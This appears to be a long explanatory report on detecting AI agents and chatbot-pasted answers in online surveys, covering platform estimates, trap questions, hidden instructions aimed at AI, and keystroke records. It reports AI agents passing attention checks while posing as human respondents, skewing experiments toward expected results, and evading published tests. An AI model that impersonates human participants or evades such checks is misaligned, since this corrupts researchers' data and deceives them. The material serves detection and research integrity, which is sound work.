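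A bored person using an ordinary browser should pass an environment check, which looks for signs of automation, but can fail a test that asks for something people find easy and machines find hard. The 2.4% failure rate comes from people tested in person, who had good reason to concentrate. Respondents at home may be more distracted and fail more often.

The estimates depend heavily on how often people at home fail the tests through carelessness. If every agent fails and people at home fail as rarely as people tested in person, agents make up about 4% of respondents on the best platform and 40% on the worst. If 6% of people at home fail through carelessness, the best platform may have no agents. Even if we generously assume that carelessness makes 20% of people on the worst platform fail, agents still make up about 26% of respondents there, which is a serious problem. All of these figures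 are too low if some agents pass.

Human respondents can also fail tests meant to catch bots. In a smaller study, *Searching for survey bots*, Gasior (2026) gave altered optical illusions and similar tasks to 200 Americans who had already passed the usual quality checks of Conjointly, a survey company. Between 8 and 16 failed consistently enough to look like bots, depending on how common he assumed bots to be. But many of these respondents had rushed, and they used a wide variety of devices, whereas a large bot operation would probably run on similar machines. After leaving out the people who rushed, Gasior estimated that at most 2% to 3% were bots, and he thought the true figure was probably lower. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, describes a test in which tasks of this kind wrongly flagged 29% of human participants.

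Other researchers have mistaken odd human data for bot responses. The Association for Psychological Science describes a study by Webb and Tangney that used unfiltered Mechanical Turk data and treated failed attention checks as proof of bots. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* comes from a team that had earlier suspected, from patterns in response times, that bots had entered one of their Prolific datasets. The team later accepted a critic's demonstration that those patterns were not enough to show that bots were present.

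A different test also suggests that few Prolific respondents are AI agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a paper on legal interpretation, cites a benchmark in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video attention check, compared with 17% of 240 agent runs. If agents on Prolific resembled those in the benchmark, they could make up no more than 2% or 3% of respondents, because a larger share would have pulled the pass rate below 98%. This estimate would miss agents designed to handle video.

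For the better platforms, the counts are therefore closer than they appear from the headlines. Neither is much evidence of how many people paste in a chatbot's answers. The Prolific-funded study measured this separately and found rates similar to those in earlier work. For a study of beliefs about chatbots, pasted answers are the more pressing risk on a vetted panel.

### The dispute over the low count

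Retraction Watch asked Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, about the Prolific-funded study. Westwood had alarmed the survey industry in 2025 with an AI agent that could pass standard survey checks. He objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that nobody outside the company can verify the findings, because it has not shared its checker. He also said he had declined an invitation to collaborate on the study.

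Gordon and one other author work for Prolific, and a third used to advise it. The others are academics, who told Retraction Watch that the company had not paid them for their contributions. Gordon defended the checker by saying that it made no mistakes in Prolific's own laboratory test. In his article on safeguards, he had also invited Westwood to run his agent against the company's checks.

Gordon and some of his allies had already accused Westwood of a similar lack of openness. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) complained that he had withheld his agent's code, so nobody could test his central claims independently. They also argued that he had failed to distinguish three things: people using a chatbot to help them answer, an agent completing a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent operating on a panel without human involvement. Westwood had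 demonstrated the second. The third would require an agent to build a credible account history and maintain it under the platform's scrutiny. They wrote the letter in February 2026, before Westwood criticised the Prolific-funded study, and the journal they sent it to rejected it in May.

The financial objection applies more strongly to some findings than to others. A company that sells survey answers benefits when customers believe that the answers come from humans, but the study also found few agents at most of Prolific's competitors. The finding that direct panels offer the best data and the best value favours Prolific much more directly. The authors registered their plan in advance, which limited their freedom to pick flattering results afterwards, but they could still have chosen favourable measures at the start.

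The closed checker is the harder problem. Prolific tested it on five agents, which each completed the survey 25 times, so its perfect score shows only that it recognises those five designs. A sixth design could get past it every time, and the field study would record those responses as human. Gordon's invitation to Westwood would help, but testing one more agent would add little evidence. Outsiders need to be able to test the checker on many agents, including new ones, that the company hasn't chosen.

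CloudResearch proposed something like this for its own detector, with a contest that offers $50,000 to anyone who builds an agent that can evade it. Each round mixes 500 verified humans with 500 agents, and an independent team at MIT judges the results and publishes the detection and false positive rates. The company planned a round every three months because a detector that catches every current agent may miss a new one. However, a contest can only test the agents that people enter, and someone with an undetectable agent might earn more by using it on surveys than by revealing it for the prize.

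More independent evidence should come from *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026), a registered study of AI use among about 3,000 Prolific participants, with comparison samples from other platforms, that runs until the end of December 2026. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead. Any published rate will soon be out of date, so researchers should test the platform during their own studies instead of relying on one.

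### Proof of a unique person

Westwood thinks identity technology could solve much of the problem. He says in Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) that ways to verify that participants are human already exist and that only the will to use them is missing. The most developed proposal is the personhood credential, a digital certificate that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who they are.

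In the scheme Adler and colleagues describe, an issuer, such as a government office, first checks that the applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential from it. The check requires some offline evidence, such as a passport or a visit in person, because an AI cannot go to an office. The holder keeps the credential on her device. When a website requires proof, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without disclosing anything else. This shows that she holds a valid credential and, if she allows it, that she has not used it on that website before. Neither the website nor the issuer can trace what she does elsewhere, even if they cooperate.

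A survey platform could allow one account per credential, so someone banned for fraud could not simply return under a new name. The platform also would not need to store copies of passports. The credential would not link people's answers to their legal names, which could make it easier to ask them about embarrassing beliefs, such as being in love with a chatbot.

The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately, and Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single institution controls who can take part online. One person might therefore hold four accounts on a platform that accepted credentials from four issuers, though that is still far better than a hundred. The credential also doesn't show the holder's age, country or use of chatbots, so a respondent could still lie to qualify for a study unless the platform asked for further proof.

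A credential also doesn't show who is using the account. Adler and colleagues expect that if a service let people open unlimited accounts with one credential, "authentication farms" would appear, where people verify accounts and then hand them over to AI. Expiry dates and repeated checks make it harder to sell a credential permanently, but they don't stop its owner from verifying herself and then letting an agent take over. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could do this with a single account, but argue that limiting each person to a few accounts would keep the damage small. For a researcher, the damage depends on how many people do it. If a thousand panel members each delegate one survey, the researcher gets a thousand machine-written responses, each under a different person's credential.

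Some companies now offer such delegation as a feature. In March 2026, World, a company that issues digital identities to people after scanning their irises, launched AgentKit, a toolkit that lets verified people delegate their identity to AI agents (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). World calls the result a "human-backed agent" (The Defiant, *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*). Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* describes a later version that lets individuals send such agents across the internet to do tasks. Proof of human backing is useful to a shop, which mostly needs to know that a real customer stands behind an order, but a survey researcher needs the person's own opinion. A platform could turn away agents that identify themselves, but an agent working through its owner's ordinary account doesn't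 have to identify itself.

*Who Answered This Survey?* contrasts an operator who generates hundreds of accounts with no real people behind them with a real panel member who has an AI agent fill in a survey while he watches television. Personhood credentials would make the first scheme very hard to run. The panel member would hold a valid credential, so a researcher could catch him only through his answers or how they were entered.

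## Using attention checks and trap questions

When a panel member with a valid account has an AI agent complete a survey, the researcher can first detect this through the survey questions. Researchers have long used attention checks, which have a known right answer and catch respondents who don't read the questions. More recently they have added trap questions, which people and machines tend to answer differently. Both depend on assumptions about what people and machines can do, and several of those assumptions no longer hold.

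### What each kind of check assumes

The simplest check tells respondents which answer to give. The student surveys in *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) included an item telling students to select 7, "completely agree". Anyone who reads the item can follow it, so a wrong answer suggests that the respondent wasn't reading. Comprehension checks and logic puzzles also require some thought. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) used a passage about a disease that threatens 600 lives. Exactly 400 people die under one programme, while the other is a gamble in which either nobody dies or all 600 do. The respondent has to say which programme has the more certain effect.

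In a consistency check, respondents give the same information twice. Respondents to the student surveys gave their age at the start and their date of birth at the end. Gordon asked people how much they preferred working in teams to working alone, and later asked whether they preferred to work alone. Researchers who use these checks assume that someone who invents answers will lose track of them. Researchers also ask about impossible claims, such as living in Roscoville, Alabama, a town that doesn't exist, and assume that careless or dishonest respondents will say yes.

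Researchers designed all of these checks for people and crude scripts. A "reverse shibboleth" is meant for language models. It is a task that machines can do but most people can't, such as writing a program in the old computer language FORTRAN or quoting the US Constitution exactly. A correct answer suggests that a machine responded, but the check misses machines that don't attempt the task.

Some checks address the AI directly. Westwood's survey told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* hid an instruction in white text on a white background, next to a request for feedback. The instruction was to mention hazelnut as a favourite ice-cream flavour, and the study excluded anyone who did. Hidden instructions work only if the software reads text that people can't see and obeys it. A screen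 reader, which reads web pages aloud to blind people, may also read out the hidden text, so a blind respondent could fail.

Visual traps, also called cognitive traps, exploit the way models process pictures. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (Anders, Buder and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the central circles plainly differ in size. People see the difference, but AI agents judged the circles to be equal, as if they had recognised the famous picture. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) notes that models' training data contains such pictures along with their explanations, so a model can give the textbook answer without examining the picture. DOT-BI uses movement instead,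 asking respondents to read a value hidden among moving dots. Of 182 managers on Prolific, 181 got it right, in an average of 10.7 seconds.

A CAPTCHA is an automated test that visitors must pass before a website lets them continue, such as typing out distorted letters or sliding a puzzle piece into place. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores each visit from 0 (probably a bot) to 1 (probably a person) by how human the browsing looks, without setting a puzzle.

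### Westwood's synthetic respondent

Westwood's study appeared in the journal *PNAS* in November 2025. He built an agent on OpenAI's o4-mini model and gave it a new persona for each trial, with an age, sex, race, education, income, state and party. He tested it on 20 attention checks from published research, 300 times each. The agent made 10 errors in these 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%, and made none on 18 of the 20 checks.

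The 99.8% comes only from the 6,000 attention-check trials, not from the 43,000 tests mentioned in the press release. The paper reports 43,800 evaluations across all 139 questions, including questions about rent, children, personality and politics that have no right answer.

The agent did about as well on other kinds of check. It never claimed to have visited the moon or to live in Roscoville, and it always typed 17. It declined 97.7% of the reverse shibboleths, saying in various ways that it didn't know. However, its personas named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for the public, although the rate fell to 30% for personas who had not finished high school.

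To save time, Westwood collected most of these answers directly from the model instead of having the agent work through a live web page. The 99.8% figure therefore shows that a model can answer the checks. As Rothschild and colleagues objected, it is weaker evidence that an agent could complete a whole survey unnoticed, and even weaker evidence that it could remain on a managed panel. The checks are still unreliable, because they depend on answers that a model can supply.

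Westwood also calculated how few fake responses could mislead a pollster. He took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, averaging about 1,600 respondents each. Adding between 10 and 52 responses would have changed which candidate was ahead, and adding 55 to 97 would have given the new leader a lead larger than the margin of error. So few were needed because the race was close, and a one-point lead among 1,600 people is 16 people. Westwood did not attack any real polls, and an attacker would need accounts that the pollster happened to sample. He thinks that samples recruited by home address are probably immune.

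Agents can also distort an experiment when nobody has told them to. Westwood gave his agent a well-known experiment on whether people are more willing to support a military strike on a non-democracy than on a democracy. In an earlier study with human participants, 50% supported a strike on a non-democracy and 41% supported one on a democracy. Among the agent's personas, the figures were 57% and 23%, so the gap grew from 9 points to 34. The agent could usually guess what the researchers expected to find. In a second experiment, on welfare, it added only about 3 points to the effect, so the distortion varies a lot between studies. Agents in a study of chatbot persuasion might similarly report changing their minds because the design suggests they should.

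### Small models and the code behind the page

Small, freely downloadable language models can pass these checks. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) built a survey with one attention check on a page of written questions and another on a page of pictures. They ran three such models through the survey 200 times each on one computer. The models passed both checks in every run that completed the survey, and all 600 runs took about three hours.

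None of these models could see the pictures, so they picked the right ones using the written descriptions and meaningful file names that web designers routinely include in a page's code. Panda and colleagues replaced these with meaningless labels and ran the models again. The models still completed the survey, but their accuracy on the picture page fell sharply, and on its attention check they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

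Removing the picture descriptions was a much weaker defence against a model that could process screenshots. Panda and colleagues tried three small models of this kind. Two never finished the survey. The third still passed the picture check at a high rate without the descriptions, though it made more mistakes on the other picture questions. Commercial agents can work from screenshots too. Removing the descriptions also stops blind respondents from answering the questions.

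### How newer traps perform

Traps that exploit weaknesses in machine vision have worked best. *A Framework for Detecting AI Agents in Online Research* tested six such traps on 1,007 people from Prolific and 526 AI agents. The traps caught 97.1% of the agents and wrongly flagged 4.1% of the people, while ordinary attention checks caught only 2.3% of the agents. Gordon's three similar traps caught every agent but wrongly flagged 29% of people. The choice of illusions may explain some of the difference in false positives. The pass rule also matters, because Gordon required people to get all three right. If people have a 10% chance of misjudging each picture, 27% of them will make at least one mistake.

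Rilla and colleagues found much more uneven results when they put several checks into one survey and had nine agent set-ups each complete it 40 times in early 2026. The table gives the share of runs that each check caught.

| Check | Lowest share caught for any set-up | Highest share caught for any set-up | Set-ups caught in at least half of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered illusion | 0% | 43% | 0 of 9 |
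| Checkbox that people can't see | 3% | 100% | 7 of 9 |
| Question about AI use | 0% | 40% | 0 of 9 |
| Most effective hidden instruction | 0% | 100% | 5 of 9 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 0% | 100% | 3 of 9 |
| Cloudflare's bot detection | 0% | 0% | 0 of 9 |

The hidden instruction caught five set-ups on every run, which all used the same open-source browser extension, but it never caught the four commercial products. Other hidden instructions caught almost nothing. Anders and colleagues note that hidden items can catch agents that read a page's code but miss those that work from screenshots, which probably explains such splits. Comet, an agent from the search company Perplexity, passed each check in the table on at least 82% of its runs. A researcher who used only one of these checks could easily have missed most of the agents, even though nobody had tuned the agents to avoid detection.

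CAPTCHAs have been growing less effective for longer. *Creating a Bot-tleneck for malicious AI* (Rodriguez and Oppenheimer, 2024) notes that in 2014 Google built a program that could solve one of the hardest text puzzles then in use 99.8% of the time. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, solved 90% on uncluttered pages, and four of the five leading models solved every distorted-text puzzle. The models succeeded less often when the software also checked whether the clicks and drags were consistent with solving the puzzle. *Battling the Bots and Defending Against Fraudulent Responses* describes a survey of people with long COVID that bots corrupted even though it had a CAPTCHA from the start.

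Reports on reCAPTCHA v3 conflict, partly because researchers use different thresholds. *Imposters, Bots, and Other Threats to Data Integrity in Online Research*, a literature review, rates reCAPTCHA as no longer effective. Many researchers flag only scores below 0.5. In Gordon's test, agents averaged 0.69 and people averaged 0.98. A threshold of 0.9 caught 96% of the agents but wrongly flagged 7% of the people.

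### How strict screening can raise the machine share

People fail attention checks because their minds wander. Justin Sulik, a researcher quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, points out that attention lapses even when people watch films for pleasure, and that one lapse doesn't make the rest of someone's answers poor. In Gordon's test, 14% of the human participants, chosen for their high approval ratings, failed the attention checks, while Westwood's agent failed 0.2% of the time. Passing a check is therefore no longer evidence that a respondent is human, and failing one is often a sign of a tired person rather than a machine.

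Some researchers still treat a failed check as a sign of either inattention or AI use. In a study from *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, 509 participants had to type a highlighted word, "fiSH", with the same capital letters. The researchers excluded 69 of them (14%) to remove "AI-generated or inattentive responses". Carelessness could account for all 69 failures, and an AI agent that follows instructions well would have passed.

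Strict screening can make contamination by AI agents worse. Suppose that a survey recruits 500 light chatbot users and 500 heavy users, and that 100 of the heavy users have an agent answer for them. The researcher includes five attention checks and removes anyone who fails any of them. If people who answer for themselves have a 10% chance of a lapse on each check, 59% of them pass all five. If the agents fail as rarely as Westwood's did, 99% of them pass all five. The researcher keeps 295 light users, 236 heavy users and 99 agents. The agents' share of the sample rises from 10% to almost 16%, and their share of the heavy-user group rises from 20% to 30%. Screening has made the comparison between heavy and light users less trustworthy, even though the survey looks cleaner.

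In general, screening multiplies the ratio of agents to people by the agents' pass rate divided by the people's pass rate. In the example, that is 0.99 divided by 0.59, or about 1.7. The real effect would usually be smaller, because lapses tend to cluster in the same careless people, so more than 59% would pass all five checks. The effect also shrinks if the researcher removes only those who fail at least two of the five checks, in which case 92% of the people stay and the agents' share rises only to about 11%.

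Screening can also lower the share of agents in a sample. The five agents in Gordon's study passed the attention checks 68% of the time, less often than the people did. At those rates, screening would cut a 10% share of agents to 8%. But Gordon reports that only one of the five, an agent that Prolific had built itself, failed at a significant rate, and that some of the others did better than people. So the effect of screening depends on which agents are in the sample, which the researcher generally doesn't know.

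Attention checks are even less effective at detecting AI-assisted answers. A respondent who pastes open questions into a chatbot can still read the multiple-choice items herself and pass as easily as anyone else. A reverse shibboleth, a question that is easy for AI but hard for people, might catch her if she looks up the answer, but it would also catch someone who uses a search engine out of curiosity.

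Excluding people who fail AI tests can also remove real opinions. At the end of the survey in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, respondents rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who had failed an AI test gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who had passed. On Mechanical Turk, excluding those who failed lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer reliably different from the average among people tested in person. If the failed tests came from AI agents, the exclusion corrected the estimate. But some may have come from people who used AI to help with their answers and sincerely thought this was acceptable. Excluding them would make the public look more disapproving than it is.

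### What the older checks are still good for

Attention checks are still useful for their original purpose. According to the review of the literature, they help to find people who put in minimal effort and some kinds of bot, but not determined fraudsters. Careless answers do enough damage that a survey is usually better with a few easy checks than with none.

Simple questions also catch older scripted bots. Rodriguez and Oppenheimer asked 906 Mechanical Turk respondents to describe odd pictures, such as an ice sculpture of two feet, and to say what would happen to the sculpture on a warm day. Three assistants graded the answers and judged 171 respondents to be possible bots because none of their answers made sense (one wrote "SNOW"), while reCAPTCHA v3 flagged only 16. Respondents also answered questions such as whether a car horn, chilli oil, socks or buffalo sauce is generally the loudest.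 Those whose descriptions were clearly human scored 99.7% on these questions and the suspected bots scored 49%, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the suspected bots may have been people who were distracted or knew little English. A current language model would easily answer the car horn question, and Rodriguez and Oppenheimer expected AI to become able to answer their questions.

### How long a trap lasts

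Westwood expects any question that tricks particular models to stop working soon, because the models improve so quickly. The results for the altered illusion in Rilla and colleagues' survey support him. The psychologist Tomer Ullman had described illusions of this type in 2024, and by early 2026 the item caught each set-up in at most 43% of its runs and never caught two of them.

Traps don't always lose effectiveness steadily. *A Framework for Detecting AI Agents in Online Research* tested its traps on 34 models released over two years and found that newer models did not consistently do better, since a new design can remove one weakness and introduce another. An old trap may therefore start working again, but researchers can't count on it. Because the evidence doesn't give a reliable lifespan for a trap, it would be prudent to plan for months rather than years and to retest whenever a major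 new model comes out.

Trap questions probably stop working sooner once they are published. For *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, outside experts built six agents without seeing the survey, and the tests caught all six on every run. The tests never caught a seventh agent, whose designer knew them and could practise on them. That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run when participants earned $1, so it would have lost money. This may not protect surveys for long, because the cost of agents has been falling fast, according to Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*. They also argue that each published set of tests shows operators which behaviours to suppress, and that removing the agents a test catches leaves behind those it misses.

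Researchers therefore have a reason to keep their traps secret, but other scientists need to see a study's methods to assess it. A reasonable compromise is to write new ones for each study, keep them private while the survey is running, and publish them with the results.

### Piloting a trap

A pilot has to measure how often a trap catches agents and how often it wrongly flags people. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports on 12 tests, tried on 211 people in person and on several agents. Only five were useful, meaning that fewer than 2% of the people and more than 40% of commercial agents with simple instructions failed them. These were a measure of typing patterns, a multi-part reverse shibboleth, two hidden instructions and reCAPTCHA v3. Some of the other tests caught fewer than 5% of the agents, and more than 16% of the people failed the rest.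 Without the in-person group, the researchers could have blamed agents for failures that were due to a hard question.

Items that use the same technique can perform very differently. Gordon's reverse shibboleths caught only 47% of agents and wrongly flagged 31% of people, but the multi-part version was one of the five successes in the other study. Each item needs its own pilot, even if it closely resembles one that worked elsewhere.

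*Submit a Cognitive Trap*, a page that collects new traps for a public repository, requires that more than 75% of people pass each trap. Its organisers excluded one that only 47% passed. But a 75% pass rate is too low for deciding which respondents to exclude. In a survey of 950 people and 50 agents, a trap that a quarter of the people failed would wrongly flag about 238 people, compared with 19 if only 2% failed.

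The human group should include people who resemble the study's respondents, such as older people, people with little formal education, those answering in a second language and those using phones or screen readers. Westwood warns that harder puzzles can drive out such people. Testing some of the group at home would show how much ordinary distraction adds to the failure rate, though the researcher would first have to verify who they are.

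Researchers should run several current agents through the finished survey rather than just paste the question into a chatbot, because an agent's browser software can matter as much as its model. The repository suggests at least ten trials in separate sessions. That is enough to weed out a bad trap but not to show that a trap is reliable, since an agent that passes a quarter of the time would still fail all ten trials in about 6% of such pilots. Asking a colleague to build an agent without seeing the questions is also worthwhile, because people who use agents for profit won't necessarily choose the products the researcher has tested.

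## Recording how answers are entered

A trap question stops working once machines can answer it the way people do. Researchers can also record how each answer is entered. These records, called process data, include keystrokes, pasting, timing and switches to other windows. They are particularly good at revealing pasted chatbot answers, which attention checks mostly miss.

### What a survey page can record

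When someone types, clicks, scrolls or moves the mouse on a web page, the browser generates an event, and a short script in the page can save the event and its time. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) gives a typical list of the data saved, based on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. The list covers key presses and releases, mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and a marker that helps distinguish real input from events simulated by a script. A page can also record copied and pasted text and detect when the respondent leaves its window, but it can't detect which window they went to or anything on their phone.

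Keystrokes are the most direct evidence. If an answer has 300 characters and the page recorded 12 key presses, the respondent didn't type it there. A paste event shows that the respondent pasted text, and the pasted words show whether it came from the survey or from elsewhere. Leaving the window just before pasting suggests that the respondent copied the text from another program. Very even typing, or a cursor that jumps straight from one button to the next, suggests automation. All these signs can have innocent explanations. Dictation software and predictive text produce words without matching keystrokes, some people draft their answers in a word processor, and most phones have no mouse movements to record.

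The script can also read details of the browser environment, such as plug-ins, screen size and time zone, but these are less useful for detecting agents that run in ordinary browsers. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven AI agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on an experimental website. Some agents had identical browser details, but typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished all seven from the students and from one another. For example, some agents pasted their text, and some repeatedly deleted and retyped it. The researchers' classifier detected every agent, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection detected only one. But they trained and tested the classifier on the same seven agents, so it might not detect others.

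### Consent and privacy

A full keystroke log records things the respondent decided not to say. If she types that her chatbot loves her, then deletes the sentence, the researcher still has it. If she pastes the wrong text, the log may contain a password or a private message. This is a serious intrusion in a survey about embarrassing beliefs, and people who know about the logging may answer less frankly.

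Participants should know that researchers are recording how they enter their answers. Xu and Malkin used the consent form to tell participants that the study would record IP addresses, typing, clicks and mouse movements. Some commercial tools collect more. CloudResearch advertises a survey tool that records every session, including the mouse's path, and contains "surreptitious measures" for detecting AI. A researcher can keep the details of a check private and still tell participants what data she collects and why.

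She can also collect less data. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends logging only metadata about input, such as whether a respondent typed or pasted, and never sensitive content. But then nobody can later check where pasted words came from, or whether the respondent's keystrokes could have produced the answer. As a compromise, she can run these checks in the respondent's browser and store only the results, such as "pasted 40 words from outside the survey". IP addresses can help identify people, so Wang and colleagues hashed them (replaced each with a scrambled code) before storing them.

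Researchers should still pay participants whose records look suspicious. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including participants they suspected of using AI. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* says that the precautions it recommends can help researchers decide which data to exclude, but aren't enough on their own to justify rejecting a participant. It also tells researchers not to use its bot check in studies where participants need accessibility tools.

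### Copying the question and pasting an answer

Xu and Malkin tested how much these records reveal about AI-assisted answers. In July and August 2025 they surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy, 150 from Prolific and 100 from Amazon Mechanical Turk, all with approval rates above 98%. The basic survey took about five minutes, paid $1.25 and ran on both platforms. Two other versions, a longer one and one that asked people not to use AI, ran only on Prolific. A version that blocked copying and pasting ran only on Mechanical Turk.

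Of the participants who were free to copy and paste, 30.7% did one or the other at least once, so a single copy or paste was weak evidence of AI use. The main rule therefore flagged people only if they had both copied text from the survey and pasted text from outside it, ignoring passages of fewer than ten words. It would not flag people who copied an unfamiliar term to look it up but pasted nothing, or people who ran their own draft through a grammar checker without copying any of the survey's text. Xu and Malkin also flagged anyone who pasted at least once per open question or admitted at the end to having used AI.

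These rules flagged 8% of participants in the basic survey on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. All the Prolific participants denied using AI, including those whose records looked suspicious. On Mechanical Turk, 38.8% admitted it, and the pasting rules had flagged most of them. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related IP addresses, so the group may not have been 49 independent people.

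Xu and Malkin had no ground truth about who had used a language model, and they derived their rules from the same responses they then classified. The 8% and 83.7% are therefore rates of suspicious behaviour, and the study cannot give true or false positive rates. Two researchers who read the answers judged 11 of the flagged participants to be human and suspected 6 whom the rules had not flagged. An earlier pilot did provide ground truth by randomly assigning 88 students to use a model or not, but the students behaved too differently from online participants. For example, they did not browse other websites during the survey.

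### Window switches, clicks, time and two odd questions

Leaving the survey window was a much weaker sign than pasting. Xu and Malkin tried flagging everyone who left at least as many times as there were open questions. The result agreed with the main rules for 79.9% of participants, only slightly better than the 76.9% agreement from flagging nobody. The published figures imply that this test caught 24 of the 46 suspects and flagged 18 of the 153 other participants.

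Mouse clicks did not help identify suspects, who averaged 71.8 clicks while the others averaged 69.1. The suspects' median time was about 10 minutes, compared with about 6 for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant. Removing the fastest respondents, a common way to clean survey data, would therefore probably leave most of these suspects in.

Suspects did answer two simple open questions differently from the others. One was "If you could have dinner with anyone, who would it be?" Sixteen of the 46 suspects named a scientist, most often Alan Turing, and only one of the 153 others did. The others were more likely to choose a relative, a friend or a performer such as Taylor Swift. The other question was about the shape of a red ball. About 80% of suspects called it a sphere or spherical, while 69% of the others called it round or a circle.

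Neither question is good enough to exclude people by itself. Flagging people who want to dine with a scientist would miss 30 of the 46 suspects, and flagging those who say "sphere" could wrongly flag up to 31% of the others. Answer length may be a better clue. On the red ball question, 41% of suspects wrote more than one word, compared with 6% of the others. Xu and Malkin recommend using such questions to supplement the behavioural records.

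All these comparisons have a serious weakness. In the study, 41 of the 46 suspects came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific, so comparing the two groups is nearly the same as comparing the two platforms. The difference in platform may explain why only 67.4% of suspects passed a reading comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though the three chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried all answered it correctly. The suspects may have pasted answers to the open questions and clicked carelessly through the rest. They were also more likely to say they had operated a drone and were comfortable with one filming them in their bedroom. That resembles the yes-saying of ordinary bogus respondents, so it isn't good evidence that AI use changes people's answers to closed questions.

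### What undetected pasting does to a result

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* avoids the platform problem because all 928 participants in its three studies, run from May to July 2025, came from Prolific. A script flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers then compared each flagged participant's keystrokes with the final text to see whether that person could have typed it.

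About 9% of participants submitted text that they apparently hadn't typed, although the studies had taken measures to deter this. Xu and Malkin's figure from the same summer was 8%. The manual comparison makes the 9% figure stronger evidence than a count of paste events, but it can't identify what wrote the text, so the paper describes the answers as consistent with AI assistance "or other forms of outsourced responding".

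The flagged participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move an average person above about 93% of the population, so a researcher who took high scores as a sign of careful work would have favoured them. But their answers to questionnaire scales were less consistent, which fits the idea that people who paste their written answers may pay little attention to the rest. The flagged participants were also more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, possibly because some people were using several accounts.

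In simulations, leaving this much cheating undetected reduced measured effects by 10% and increased the number of participants needed by up to 30%. Simple arithmetic gives similar figures. If a tenth of participants answer the same way whatever treatment they receive, the average difference between the treatment and control groups shrinks by a tenth. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so it rises by about 23% (1/0.9² ≈ 1.23). Unusually high scores from the people who paste can also make scores more variable, which increases the required sample size further.

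A study that needed 1,000 participants might therefore need 1,300. The extra 300 would restore its chance of detecting an effect, but the estimated effect would still be too small. This calculation is also valid only if pasting is equally common in both groups, which is unlikely when a study compares heavy chatbot users with light ones.

### Asking people not to use AI

One version of Xu and Malkin's survey opened with a page explaining that the researchers wanted the real opinions of real people and asking participants to agree not to use AI. The rules flagged none of the 50 participants in this version and 4 of 50 in the basic version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

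Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, tested requests not to use AI on a text-summarising task. They estimated AI use with a classifier trained on machine summaries and on human summaries written before language models were available. According to Prolific's guide, a request that gave reasons reduced AI use from 10.9% to 7.1%. Summarising is laborious for people and easy for a model, so participants may be more tempted to use AI for it than for an opinion survey.

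Requests not to use AI had a clearer effect on AI agents. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin ran three commercial agents through their surveys. Without a request, Claude's agent completed 17 of 30 runs and Perplexity's completed 21. With one, Claude's completed none and Perplexity's completed 7, in each of which it chose an option stating that it could not guarantee it would not use AI. Google's Gemini agent refused the survey with or without the request. In response to a direct question about AI use, the other two almost always disclosed it. Both a request and a direct question are therefore worth including, since they take almost no effort to add, though neither will stop someone determined to cheat. Mentioning AI may also make honest participants warier, so the request should be short and polite.

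### Why blocking paste can worsen the data

A few lines of code can disable pasting, and Wharton's *Protect Qualtrics Surveys from Bots* says this should stop most low-effort respondents from submitting machine-written text. Xu and Malkin tried it with 51 people on Mechanical Turk. They estimated that at least 27.5% had used a language model, far below the 83.7% they had flagged when pasting was possible. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers could no longer apply their rules about pasting and had to judge each response individually.

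Many of the remaining answers were useless. In 29.4% of responses, participants answered an open question with something like "yes" or wrote something unrelated, such as "traffic jam" for a question about data policies. Another 13.7% of responses had no keystroke records, which never happened in the other versions, so some participants had probably interfered with the script. One participant still submitted a 72-word explanation of why Ada Lovelace would make a good dinner guest.

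The most likely reason is that blocking paste removed an easy way to answer without giving people a reason to make an effort, so those who had no interest in writing an opinion typed whatever the page would accept. For a study of beliefs, an answer like "traffic jam" may do less harm than a fluent chatbot essay, because the researcher can recognise it and discard it. But she still loses a respondent, along with her best evidence of who would have pasted.

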